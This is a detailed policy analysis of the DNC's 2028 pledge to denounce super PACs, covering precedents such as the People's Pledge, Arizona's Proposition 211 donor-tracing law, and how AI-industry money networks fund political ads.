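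| Leading the Future funds a new super PAC, which praises Garcia | Garcia probably denounces the new super PAC as well | The new name at once, the funder's perhaps months later | No, because "specific organization" has no definition |
| Leading the Future makes transfers but buys no ads | Nobody denounces Leading the Future | Its transfers and donors, from FEC reports | Almost, though a rival could dispute "pay for" |
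| Leading the Future funds a company or trade association, which praises Garcia | Nobody, unless the buyer is really a political committee | The buyer's name at once, and Leading the Future's from later FEC reports | Yes for an established association, no for a front company |
| A nonprofit thanks Governor Lee for signing an AI law | Lee denounces the nonprofit if the DNC finds that the ads promote Lee's candidacy | The nonprofit's name | No |

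### Do layered transfers defeat the rule?

Citation Needed complains that layers of committees obscure where money came from, and those layers might also defeat a rule that looks only at the last one. Tharp (2026), in *With 2028 debates announcement, DNC leans into performative politics, offers little details*, credits the DNC with good intentions but finds "a lack of understanding of how outside groups operate nowadays". He expects "a bit of a mess" once candidates, donors and consultants start testing the rules. Tharp describes himself as a longtime detractor of the party's chairman, but that doesn't make his prediction wrong.

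The DNC's rule applies to an ad regardless of who originally supplied the money, so transfers between super PACs would not get around it. If the Brockmans' money passed through ten super PACs before paying for a commercial for Garcia, the tenth would still have to put its name on the commercial, and Garcia would still have to denounce it. Transfers would defeat a ban on corporate money, however, because the DNC could not enforce one without finding the original donor.

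That seems right to us but incomplete. The rule's weak point is that it depends on the buyer's legal form, which a donor can exploit with one transfer or none. If Greg Brockman bought $5 million of television time for Garcia in his own name, Garcia would not have to denounce the ad, because Brockman is neither a super PAC nor a 501(c)(4) group. Every viewer would know who had paid. The rule therefore exempts the most open way of buying the ad but requires a denunciation when the same money goes through Think Big.

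The DNC says it wants to limit the influence of "dark money and outside spending", but anyone who gives this reply has to concede that the rule directly addresses only outside spending. If Jobs and Democracy advertised for Garcia and Garcia denounced the group, everyone would have followed the rule, but the source of most of the money would be no clearer than before.

Layers of committees may also make the denunciation less painful. Few voters have heard of Think Big, so "Garcia denounces Think Big" would mean less to them than "Garcia denounces ads funded by the president of OpenAI", especially if AI is as unpopular in 2028 as it was in 2026. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. We can't infer that the AI money cost Graham the seat, but a network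 might understandably prefer a bland name on its ads.

Lee's campaign could supply the missing names in an ad of its own. It could name the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz on the day Garcia denounced Think Big, because their earlier gifts to Leading the Future are already public. It could name Public First Action, Dario Amodei and a few other individuals in an ad about Jobs and Democracy, but it could not say who gave most of the money.

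## Do candidates' denunciations affect outside spending or voters?

If Garcia denounces Think Big, the group might stop advertising, or voters might take its ads less seriously. There is no good evidence that a denunciation alone has either effect. The best evidence on spending comes from pledges that made candidates pay when outside groups helped them, and the best evidence on voters comes from experiments that varied who appeared to be behind an ad.

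### The Massachusetts pledge

Scott Brown, the Republican incumbent, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, signed the People's Pledge on 23 January 2012, after outside groups had spent millions of dollars on ads in their Massachusetts Senate race. The full text appears in Blue Mass Group's *Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising* (2012). If an outside group ran an ad that supported Warren or attacked Brown, Warren's campaign had to give half the cost of the ad to a charity of Brown's choice. Brown accepted the same terms. The campaign had to pay within three days of learning who had bought the ad and how much it cost.

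If a group had spent $1 million attacking Brown, Warren's campaign would have had to pay $500,000 out of money raised under the federal limits.

Warren would still nominally gain, getting $1 million of advertising for $500,000. But a dollar is usually worth more when the campaign spends it on its own ads. Shortly before an election, broadcasters must sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rates but may charge outside groups much more, and the campaign controls what its own ads say. Brown and Warren wrote to outside groups warning that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help", and asked television and radio stations to refuse the groups' ads.

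Outside groups first tested the pledge in March, when they bought a small amount of advertising that helped Brown, and his campaign paid the penalty. *Contracting Around Citizens United* (Sitaraman 2014) reports that no other outside group broke the truce before Election Day. Sitaraman was Warren's policy director when the campaigns drafted the pledge, but few dispute that it held.

### How much outside money did it keep out?

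Outside groups accounted for 9% of spending in Massachusetts, while they averaged 57% in that year's competitive Senate races in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio, according to Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge*. Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, also found that 36% of television ads in Massachusetts were negative, compared with 84% in the other three states.

The percentages exaggerate the difference in outside spending because Brown and Warren spent so much themselves. The Valley Advocate puts their combined spending at $82 million. Outside groups spent about $8 million, which would have been 21% of the total if the candidates had spent only $30 million.

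The dollar figures don't have this problem, and the gap is still large. Outside groups spent $135 million in the other three states, or about $45 million per race, more than five times the $8 million they spent in Massachusetts. The $8 million probably overstates the spending the pledge was meant to prevent, because some of it came before January and some presumably went to things the pledge didn't cover, such as mail.

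The comparison group has only three races, all in presidential battleground states, where national groups had other reasons to spend heavily. Brown and Warren also chose to sign the deal, and both could raise plenty of money without outside help. Candidates who depended on super PACs might never have signed it, or might have broken it.

The timing is better evidence of the pledge's effect than the comparison between states. Outside groups were advertising in Massachusetts before the pledge and almost entirely stopped afterwards, even though the race was close and both parties badly wanted to win it. It is hard to see what else would have made them stop.

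But this evidence comes from a pledge with a financial penalty. Brown's campaign had to pay when a super PAC helped him, whereas a 2028 candidate will only have to sign a statement denouncing the group. A closer precedent is the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which began with an informal agreement among candidates to reject super PAC support. The agreement collapsed, and the eventual winner, Joe Biden, never joined it, according to *What are Democrats planning for their 2028 primaries?* (Klawans, 2026). The DNC has since added a penalty for failing to denounce a group, but not for the spending itself.

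### Why few candidates signed

Two Democratic congressmen, Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch, adopted the pledge for their 2013 Senate primary. They extended it to direct mail but not robocalls, according to Common Cause's *Citizens United Snubbed by Renewed Peoples Pledge*. Five Democrats running for Markey's old House seat also signed a version, so more than two candidates can at least agree to a pledge with a financial penalty.

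Candidates who expected to need outside help were less willing to take the People's Pledge. Markey's Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, refused to sign, and GBH's *Markey Calls for People's Pledge, Gomez Balks* (2013) suggested that Brown might have lost his seat because of the pledge. Brown turned it down when he ran in New Hampshire in 2014, a decision that Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest* criticized.

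Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) counted 18 races in which a candidate proposed the pledge that year, up from two in 2012, and said the pledge had an "almost perfect track record" where candidates signed jointly. Wachob (2015), in *The People's Pledge Gimmick*, replied that Brown and Warren were still the only opponents in a congressional general election who had both signed it. Wachob wrote for the Center for Competitive Politics, which opposes limits on political spending.

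Both points are right, and together they suggest the pledge works mainly for candidates who can compete without outside money. Wachob notes that a favourite may offer the pledge knowing that a weaker opponent needs outside groups to compete. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) found that candidates were demanding the pledge as often to embarrass an opponent as to keep outside money out.

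The DNC's rule deals with this problem well. No candidate has to persuade a rival to sign, because anyone who wants to debate must sign.

Requiring only a denunciation also removes an incentive to cheat. When outside help costs a candidate money, opponents can hurt the candidate by pretending to help. Wachob gives an example from Arizona, where a public funding scheme once gave candidates extra money when outside spending helped their opponents. In 2008 a gay rights group sent out an email "supporting" a socially conservative candidate, which annoyed the candidate's own voters and brought the opponent more funding. Under the DNC's rule, a fake supporter could get at most a denunciation from Garcia, which Garcia would be happy to give.

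### Arizona's attempt at a party rule

Arizona Democrats have tried to use the party's power to impose a financial penalty on all candidates. In June 2025 their state committee voted almost unanimously to develop a "People's Primary" policy, and another committee then drafted the rules. The Arizona Democratic Party's *Amendment* would have required candidates to donate to charity the full amount of any large outside spending that helped them, rather than half.

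| | People's Pledge (2012) | Arizona draft (2025) | DNC pledge (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the candidate do? | Pay half the ad's cost to charity | Pay the full amount to charity | Sign a denunciation |
| Whose spending counts? | Any outside group, company, individual or party committee | Any outsider's, if gifts above $5,000 fund it and it passes a threshold | Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups |
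| What kinds of spending? | Television, radio and online ads | Ads, mail, field operations and events | Television, radio, digital, billboard and mail ads |
| Who answers for an attack ad? | The opponent | Whoever the ad was meant to help | Every other candidate who signed |
| What if a candidate refuses? | Bad publicity | Censure and a text message to the race's Democratic voters | Exclusion from debates |

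The $5,000 test was meant to exempt unions and other groups that collect small gifts. It would also have covered the AI networks without much tracing of their money. If Leading the Future gave Think Big $5 million, that transfer would be a gift above $5,000, whoever had originally supplied the money. But the draft gave a party panel only 72 hours to review most complaints, and a super PAC's donor report may be months away.

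The panel would also have had to decide which candidate an attack was meant to help, and it could have divided the bill among several. The DNC avoids that decision by requiring every rival to sign, which works only because signing is free. If Think Big spent $5 million attacking Lee, charging each of Lee's 19 rivals $5 million would make no sense.

The party was due to vote in September 2025, but the plan was still a proposal the following January. By then the proposed payment had fallen to half of the outside spending, and candidates who rejected the pledge would lose access to the party's voter lists, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona Democrats divided over plan to ban corporate and billionaire contributions* (2026). Some Democrats feared the plan would handicap their candidates.

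No results from the policy appear to have been published, and large outside spending continued in the state's 2026 primaries. The party's national committee for House races spent more than $500,000 supporting Marlene Galán-Woods in the 1st district, where she lost to Amish Shah, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the January version of the policy had been in force and had covered that money, she would have had to give more than $250,000 to charity.

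The Democratic Party of New Mexico's *Resolution to Establish a People's Primary Rule* (2026), drafted in February, is a similar measure, so another state may provide the first real test.

### How voters react to an unfamiliar sponsor

Attack ads seem to work better when they come from a group with a bland name than from a candidate. Brooks and Murov (2012), in *Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era*, compared reactions to attack ads from candidates and from unknown independent groups, and found that the groups' ads were more effective overall. Voters tend to think less of a candidate who attacks a rival, but the candidate faces less backlash when a group runs the attack ad instead.

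Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) tested the same idea in *Attacks without Consequence?* In three experiments, participants saw a negative ad that was identical except for its sponsor. Candidates benefited when a party made the attack for them, and they benefited more when an independent group did, most likely because many people didn't connect the candidate with the group's ad.

Naming an outside group's donors can reduce the advantage its attack ads have over a candidate's. Ridout, Franz and Fowler's *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) found that an unknown group's attack worked better than a candidate's, but that the two were about equally effective once participants learned who funded the group. An earlier experiment, Dowling and Wichowsky's *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), also found that people may discount a group's attack when they know who its donors are.

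So disclosure seems to remove a group's extra persuasiveness, but it doesn't make the ad fail. The experiments also showed people the information directly, whereas New Yorkers who saw the ads about Alex Bores would have had to search for it. Because the experiments are mostly about attacks, they are weaker evidence about an ad that praises Garcia.

No published experiment appears to have shown voters an outside ad and then a denunciation from the candidate it helped. A denunciation could weaken the ad's effect or strengthen it. If Garcia denounces Think Big for attacking Lee, some voters may decide the attack was unfair. Others may credit Garcia with decency and still think less of Lee, which would make the attack more useful to Garcia. The second outcome is a real worry under Dowling and Wichowsky's explanation, in which a group's attack helps most when voters don't blame the candidate who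 gains from it.

The standard DNC statement might have more effect if it named the group's largest known donors, which would bring it closer to what Ridout and colleagues tested. Naming donors could do little, though, when the money came from a nonprofit that keeps its donors private.

### The campaigns' objections

Greenwood reports that Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, called the rule's intention "admirable" but raised three problems. Outside groups could overwhelm candidates with negative ads, rich candidates who fund themselves could gain an unfair advantage, and the eventual nominee might have to take back a denunciation when the general election began.

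The worry about negative ads is weaker than it looks, because the pledge doesn't directly stop any group from spending. If a super PAC spends $10 million attacking Garcia, a friendly super PAC may still spend $10 million defending him, as long as Garcia denounces it when required. The pledge puts Garcia at a disadvantage only if friendly groups respect his denunciations and hostile ones don't. That could happen, since a group that wants Garcia to win has more reason to care what he says. But anyone who makes this objection is assuming that denunciations change what groups do, which is the opposite of what people who call the pledge toothless assume.

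The same is largely true of self-funders, whose advantage grows only if the pledge reduces the outside money available to everyone else. Still, under the DNC's rule, a billionaire candidate could spend $100 million of personal money on ads without denouncing anybody, while a rival who got $100,000 in help from a super PAC would have to sign a statement. Arizona's draft addressed this gap by limiting candidates to $15,000 of their own money in a primary. The DNC could try a similar condition for its debates, although a low limit would exclude some candidates.

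Flaherty's third point seems to us the most practical. The pledge covers only the primary, so a nominee could consistently say that outside groups should stay out of a contest among Democrats but are welcome to help beat a Republican. Kai Newkirk, who helped lead the Arizona effort, makes that distinction. He told the Arizona Capitol Times that imposing the limits in a general election would be "suicidal". But an opponent would quote only the denunciation in an ad. The DNC could make the quotation less damaging by wording its standard statement to object to spending in the primary rather than to the group.

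Campaign professionals also doubt that the rule will drive super PACs out of the primary. The operative who spoke to Greenwood said there was "not a chance" of that, but expected the rule to discourage redboxing, in which a campaign posts messages and suggested audiences on its public website, often in a red box, for friendly super PACs to use. This gets round the ban on coordination because the information is public. A candidate who denounced Think Big while posting instructions for it would look ridiculous, and a rival would probably point this out at the next debate.

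Rahmanan objects that the rule favours progressives, who already condemn super PACs and can sign without changing their position. Signing could be more awkward for Gavin Newsom, Pete Buttigieg or Josh Shapiro. She adds that the DNC could be accused of favouritism if it excluded a candidate, but that backing down would turn the pledge into a formality.

A supporter could reply that any rule about super PACs places a greater burden on the candidates who benefit from them. That answers the complaint about unequal burdens, but not the one about enforcement. The DNC would find it much harder to exclude the front-runner a week before a debate than to exclude a candidate polling at 1%, and candidates know this.

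### The case for the pledge

Supporters mostly defend the pledge as a beginning. Bernie Sanders called it "a major step forward" and wants the party to extend it to House and Senate primaries, according to the DNC's collection of endorsements. Warren hopes candidates will "not just take this pledge, but embrace it", so she seems to accept that a grudging signature won't achieve much. Tiffany Muller, the president of End Citizens United, said people would watch whether candidates' actions matched their words.

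The best argument for the pledge is that voters and rivals can hold a candidate to it. At present, a candidate can benefit from a super PAC without ever mentioning it. If a candidate signs a denunciation and then attends the super PAC's fundraiser, voters and rivals can point to the contradiction, even if no DNC rule forbids the visit.

A poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress found that 70% of voters and 80% of Democrats supported a ban on super PAC spending in Democratic primaries, according to Truthout's *Sunrise Calls on Next DNC Chair to Curb Corporate Influence*. But it is easy to support a ban in a poll, and that support doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over a candidate's denunciation.

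Our Revolution, a progressive group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 campaign, has promised to track publicly which candidates speak out and which stay silent when super PACs spend on their behalf, according to Common Dreams' *Our Revolution Welcomes DNC Dark Money Pledge* (2026). This could add pressure that the DNC's rule doesn't, because the DNC acts only when a rival campaign complains. Our Revolution could list an ad that no campaign had reported, and could keep asking a candidate about a group after the one denunciation the rule requires. But its list would carry no penalty, and candidates outside the party's left might dismiss it as partisan.

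### The governors' complaint

The most serious resistance so far concerns a different part of the pledge. Kentucky Governor Andy Beshear told Politico in an interview published on 5 December that the party needed "a change in this policy", and that he didn't expect many of the governors who run to sign the pledge without one. The Democratic Governors Association says the rules favour Washington insiders who already have federal campaign accounts.

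The grievance, according to Hornedo, a lawyer who has worked on election law, is that members of Congress may move money from their federal campaigns into a presidential campaign, but governors may not move money from their state campaigns. Senator Cory Booker had about $23 million in his account in mid-November, and Senator Mark Kelly had more than $26 million at the end of September. In the 2020 race, Sanders transferred about $12.7 million this way and Warren about $10.4 million.

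Hornedo replies that the pledge didn't create this gap and that withdrawing it wouldn't close it. That is true, but the pledge may make the gap harder to close. A governor who starts $20 million behind has a greater need for help from a super PAC or a party committee, and the pledge requires candidates to publicly denounce the super PAC and forbids joint fundraising with the party committee.

Beshear suggests fixing this by letting each candidate raise money jointly with one state party. A donor who had already given the candidate the $3,500 maximum could then give the state party up to $10,000 a year through the same appeal. Hornedo doubts this would help as much as it seems to. A state party may give a candidate only $5,000 per election, and he reads the Supreme Court's June ruling on coordinated party spending as applying to general elections. Before the nomination, the main benefit would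 probably be that the candidate and the party could share fundraising costs, including those of paid appeals that feature the candidate.

The change would not alter the duty to denounce super PACs. The DNC official who told Politico the rules were final also acknowledged that campaigns had raised concerns. Beshear has not said he would refuse to sign.

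## What changes would make the original donors visible, and what are the objections?

The DNC could make its rule more informative by rewriting the pledge, but the party can only repeat names that somebody has already disclosed. It can't make Public First Action or any other nonprofit disclose its donors. That would take a law like the one Arizona passed in 2022.

### What the DNC could change alone

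These four amendments are our own suggestions, based on the DNC's published rules, though the one on companies has a precedent in the pledge Arizona Democrats drafted in 2025.

If the DNC treated a network as one organisation, candidates would need to make only one denunciation. The DNC would do better to require a separate denunciation for each committee and group the network's committees together on its public tracker. Someone who looked up the committee praising Garcia would then see that the same network also pays for ads about MAGA warriors.

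To decide which committees belong together, the DNC would need a test to apply to the transfers in FEC reports, such as whether one organisation supplied more than half of a committee's money. That test would link Jobs and Democracy to Public First Action, which directly gave it about 78% of its money, but not to every group that shares one of its donors. It would fail for a new committee such as Building the Future, whose ads began before it had reported any receipts. Checking for shared treasurers or consultants would be quicker, but they often work for many committees, so the DNC would sometimes link groups that had never dealt with each other.

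The DNC could also add a group's largest known funders to the denunciation. Garcia would then denounce Think Big as a group funded by Leading the Future, whose main donors are Andreessen Horowitz and Greg and Anna Brockman. The experiments on attack ads suggest that this would be more useful to voters than Think Big's name alone. DNC staff could take the names from FEC reports, and they should fill in that part of the form because a campaign would be tempted to pick the least embarrassing donor.

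But those reports can be badly out of date. In the week of the New York primary, Public First PAC's latest report listed Michael Cohen but not Dario Amodei, who had given twice as much seven weeks earlier. Naming the largest known donor to Public First Action could also mislead voters. That donor, Anthropic, has forbidden the group to spend its $40 million on elections, so the statement would blame the company for ads that its money probably didn't buy. The DNC could reduce the risk by printing the date of each report and, where it applies, the words "has not disclosed its donors". A nonprofit might publish some names to avoid that line.

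If the DNC extended the rule to companies and trade associations, Garcia would have to denounce ads that Leading the Future paid an association to run. This would be the easiest change to administer, because the label and the spending report already name the buyer. But if the rule covered every organisation that buys ads, a candidate whom a nurses' union supported with its members' dues would have to denounce the union, and few Democrats would do that willingly. The Arizona draft avoided this problem by counting only spending funded by gifts above $5,000. Copying it would protect most unions but would require the DNC to look into donors, which the current rule does not. Garcia would also still not have to denounce ads that Greg Brockman bought in his own name, unless the rule covered individuals too.

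The DNC now accepts complaints only from campaigns' designated representatives. If voters, journalists and watchdog groups could also complain, rival candidates could no longer protect one another by keeping quiet. Each complaint would need to include a copy of the ad, the buyer's name, and the date and place it ran. But the AI networks could file complaints too. Lee's enemies might file 200 flimsy ones the day before a deadline, and DNC staff would have to read them.

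A simpler version would let DNC staff open cases themselves from the FEC's 24-hour and 48-hour reports, which name both the buyer and the candidate. The staff would miss ads that don't appear in those reports, such as the ones thanking a governor for signing a law.

### How Arizona follows the money

None of these changes would reveal who gave Public First Action the $60 million or so that did not come from Anthropic. Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act, or Proposition 211, is meant to reveal that kind of information. The Campaign Legal Center started drafting it in 2017 with Terry Goddard, a former state attorney general, according to the center's *Major Victory for Election Transparency as Arizona Disclosure Law is Upheld*. 72% of voters approved it.

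The Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) explains how the law works. In outline:

1. **Threshold.** The law applies to a group once it spends more than $50,000 on campaign media in statewide races during an election cycle, or more than $25,000 in other races. Research, polling and production count along with the ads themselves.
2. **Notice.** The group must tell donors that it may spend their money on campaign media and may have to disclose their names. It then waits 21 days before using the money, unless the donor consents in writing sooner. A donor may opt out, in which case the group can't use that money for campaign media.
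3. **Tracing.** If a donor of more than $5,000 was passing on other people's money, the group may ask in writing where it came from. The donor must then name everyone who supplied more than $2,500 of it, and any intermediaries. The chain ends at "original monies", meaning a person's own money or a business's income.
4. **Report.** The group names each original donor of more than $5,000, including those who gave through somebody else, and each intermediary that passed on more than $5,000. It reports again as its spending reaches further thresholds.
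5. **Label.** The group's ads must name its three largest original donors.

Under federal rules, a reader has to trace money to its original donors through one committee's report at a time. Arizona requires the group that buys the ads to do this tracing. It also bases the timing of donor reports on spending rather than a quarterly calendar, so a group can't spend heavily for months before its first donor list is due.

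The tracing step is the weak point because a donor has to reveal its own sources only if the group asks, and the court remarked that, "curiously", nothing expressly requires the group to ask. It left such details to the Citizens Clean Elections Commission, the state agency that enforces the law through civil penalties.

### Jobs and Democracy under Arizona's method

Arizona's law could not have covered the ads for Alex Bores, because federal law governs reporting in congressional races. It also exempts almost all political action committees, since other state laws already require them to name their contributors. A federal law that copied this exemption would not reveal the original donors in this case, because Jobs and Democracy could still list Public First Action as a contributor without naming that group's own donors.

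Suppose, then, that Congress adopted Arizona's method without the exemption. Jobs and Democracy would have to look past both of its main funders.

| Source | Money given | Would Jobs and Democracy have to name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $15.4M directly | Yes, as an intermediary |
| Public First PAC | $4.05M | Yes, as an intermediary |
| Dario Amodei | $1M to Public First PAC | Yes |
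| Michael Cohen | $500,000 to Public First PAC | Yes, if more than $5,000 of it reached Jobs and Democracy |
| Public First Action's unnamed donors | About $60M by the end of June | Yes, on the same condition, unless they opted out |
| Anthropic | $40M to Public First Action | No, because it barred election spending |
| An OpenAI employee | $5,000 to Public First PAC | No, because the gift does not exceed $5,000 |

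If all the unnamed donors opted out, Public First Action would have no money to give to Jobs and Democracy. To transfer $15.4 million, it would need at least that much from people or companies who had agreed to its use in elections, and everyone whose share exceeded $5,000 would appear in the report. We can't tell whether that would be a handful of donors or hundreds. Amodei's $1 million might not be enough to put him among the three donors on the label.

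Anthropic is absent from the list because of the Arizona law's opt-out, which lets donors bar the use of their gifts for election spending. A donor that does so is not named, even if its gift freed other money for ads.

For Think Big, the method would reveal little that a patient reader can't already find, but it would put the donors' names on the screen. Which names appear would depend on the source of a $25 million gift made in February. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) credits the gift to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz personally, while other accounts credit their firm. If the money was the firm's business income, the three names would probably be Andreessen Horowitz and the two Brockmans. If it belonged to the founders, they would take the first two places and the Brockmans, who gave equal amounts, would tie for third. Both lists assume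 that Think Big received a share of every donor's money from Leading the Future's pool.

### Labels elsewhere and the DISCLOSE Act

San Francisco requires some committees to list their largest contributors on ads and, if any of those is a committee, that committee's largest contributors. On a Think Big ad, this would add a line about who funds Leading the Future. It would reveal less about the funding of a Jobs and Democracy ad, because the extra line applies to committees and Public First Action is a nonprofit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block the rule in *No on E, San Franciscans Opposing the Affordable v. David Chiu* (2023). The judges thought any harm to the plaintiffs' right of association would be modest, according to Courthouse News.

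Alaska requires large donors to report the "true source" of their money and requires ads to name donors. Opponents argued that the labels took up too much space and repeated information already available online. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments, Courthouse News reported. The second argument is weak if the aim is to inform voters. New Yorkers who saw the Bores ads could also have checked the FEC's website, but very few people do that while watching ads.

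Democrats in Congress have repeatedly introduced the DISCLOSE Act since 2010. The version that failed to advance in the Senate in 2022 would have required an organisation that spent more than $10,000 on elections to name everyone who had given it $10,000 or more. It also treated many transfers as election spending, so an organisation would have had to report its own donors if it gave money to another that it knew, or had reason to know, had spent at least $50,000 on elections in the previous two years.

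Under the bill, Public First Action would have had to file a donor list when it paid Jobs and Democracy. Each organisation in the chain would have filed its own report, so the ad's buyer would not have had to question its donors, but a voter would still have had to put the reports together. A donor could also stay off the list by forbidding the group in writing to spend the money on elections, provided the group kept that money in a separate account. Anthropic's name would therefore probably be missing from this list as well.

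### Arizona's law in court

Proposition 211 has survived its main challenges so far. On 29 June 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court rejected the claim that the law as a whole violates the state constitution, in an opinion that four of the seven justices joined. The court let two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors continue with a narrower claim that applying the law to them would violate their right to speak freely.

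Both sides celebrated the decision. *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed*, by the challengers' law firm, Holtzman Vogel, called it a landmark. The title slightly overstates the result, because the court dismissed every claim under the constitution's privacy clause and the only surviving claim is about speech.

In *AFP v. Meyer* (2024), a federal district judge dismissed a First Amendment challenge to Arizona's voter-approved dark money law by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, but gave it a limited chance to amend its case. On 30 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the law against a conservative group's First Amendment claims, according to News From The States' *Arizona’s voter-approved dark money law defeats First Amendment challenge in appellate ruling* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center's *Federal Court Upholds Landmark Campaign Finance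 Transparency Law in Arizona* acknowledges that other challenges remain. One may be a suit by Arizona's legislative leaders, which the Arizona Supreme Court allowed to proceed in 2025 without deciding whether they were right, according to KJZZ's *AZ Supreme Court* (2025).

### Privacy and free association

Lauer (2026) argues in *Can Democrats stop 'dark money' by denouncing it?* that the DNC's pledge can't stop independent spending and that it threatens free association. These objections could be true of different groups, but they conflict when applied to the same one, since a statement that changes nothing can't frighten many donors. Leading the Future would probably ignore a denunciation, while a small nonprofit might stay out of the primary if it expected 19 candidates to condemn it. The pledge doesn't call for anyone to disclose donors' names, so the privacy objection is stronger against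 Arizona's law.

One objection is that disclosure can expose donors to retaliation. In the 1950s, Alabama's attorney general demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, when exposure could put members' jobs or safety at risk. The Supreme Court ruled for the NAACP in 1958 because disclosure would deter people from joining and the state had shown no interest strong enough to justify that effect. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the test now protected donors "only too happy to publicize their names" as fully as it had protected the NAACP's members.

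The Arizona majority accepted these precedents but distinguished them. Alabama demanded the whole membership list of one group that its officials opposed. Arizona's law applies to every group that spends above the threshold, and requires disclosure only of large gifts that pay for campaign media. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld election disclosure of this general kind, including in *Buckley* and *Citizens United*. *Bonta* fits the distinction too, since California collected donors' names whether or not a charity was involved in elections.

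The majority upheld the law, reasoning that disclosure helps voters judge a message, deters corruption and supports public confidence in elections. It also noted that Arizona required party committees to report their sources of money in 1901, before it was a state, and concluded that the people who adopted the constitution's free speech clause saw no conflict between the clause and such reporting requirements.

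None of this helps a donor who really is in danger. The dissenting justices cited recent attacks on public figures and Americans' fear of political violence. The majority replied that neither the dissenters nor the challengers had shown that Arizona's many existing disclosures led to violence or intimidation in a substantial number of cases. Arizona's law also withholds a donor's name if there is a reasonable probability that publishing it would put the donor or their family at serious risk of physical harm. That exemption doesn't cover milder reprisals, such as losing a job. An OpenAI employee who supports AI regulation might not want to be on a public list opposite the company's president. For a gift of $5,000, Arizona's rules would protect that employee better than the federal rules, which have already made gifts of that size to Public First PAC public.

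### Costs and unwanted credit

Americans for Prosperity (2024) told an Arizona court that the law imposes onerous administrative burdens. A group has to send notices, wait for replies and keep records of gifts above $2,500 for five years. That work could deter a charity with thousands of members from running one modest ad campaign, but Leading the Future could do it in an afternoon because nearly all of its money came from four people.

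A badly written law makes the burden worse. In 2023 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, ruled for Wyoming Gun Owners, which kept all its gifts in one fund. Wyoming's law required the group to disclose contributions that "relate to" its ads, and the court thought the group had no way to tell which gifts that phrase covered. In 2025 the same court upheld New Mexico's disclosure law, partly because donors could opt out.

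The 21-day wait could be awkward near an election. The Arizona dissenters said it would prevent a group from speaking if it decided to use donations in the last three weeks. The majority thought this speculative, because groups of this size may well rely on money they already hold. The dissenters seem to have had a point, judging by the AI networks. The $2.4 million that five people gave Public First PAC in June 2026 arrived about two weeks before the New York primary, and the PAC passed most of it on within days. Later that month Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, according to Axios. Under the Arizona rule, none of the PAC's new money could have paid for ads before the vote without the donors' consent. But donors may consent when they give, and getting five signatures would not have been hard.

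Another objection is that the law might blame people for ads they never chose. The challengers gave the example of someone who donates to a church, which passes the money to a group that buys campaign ads. The court answered that the right to opt out extends to the original donor, so the group may not disclose the churchgoer's name if nobody offered them a chance to refuse. That reading is sensible, but the law doesn't say who has to contact donors further up the chain, and the court left the question open.

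Even a donor who consents may not know what the ads will say, because the notice doesn't have to describe them. A Democrat might give to Public First PAC to support AI regulation and then find her name on an ad from Defending Our Values that praises Trump. She could have asked first, and the network openly backs both parties, but a "top donors" label would still suggest to most viewers that she liked the ad. Lawmakers could limit the problem by letting donors consent to some uses and not others, though each added choice means more paperwork.

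AI safety advocates want developers to disclose information so that outsiders can check their claims, and Transformer argues that the same reasoning applies to the money behind Public First Action. Without waiting for Congress, the group could ask its large donors for permission to publish their names.

The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules but doesn't think they would be enough. It also calls for stricter enforcement of independence from candidates and, ultimately, for overturning the legal framework that permits unlimited spending. Overturning it would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court willing to abandon *Citizens United*. That decision freed companies to spend, but it also upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one.
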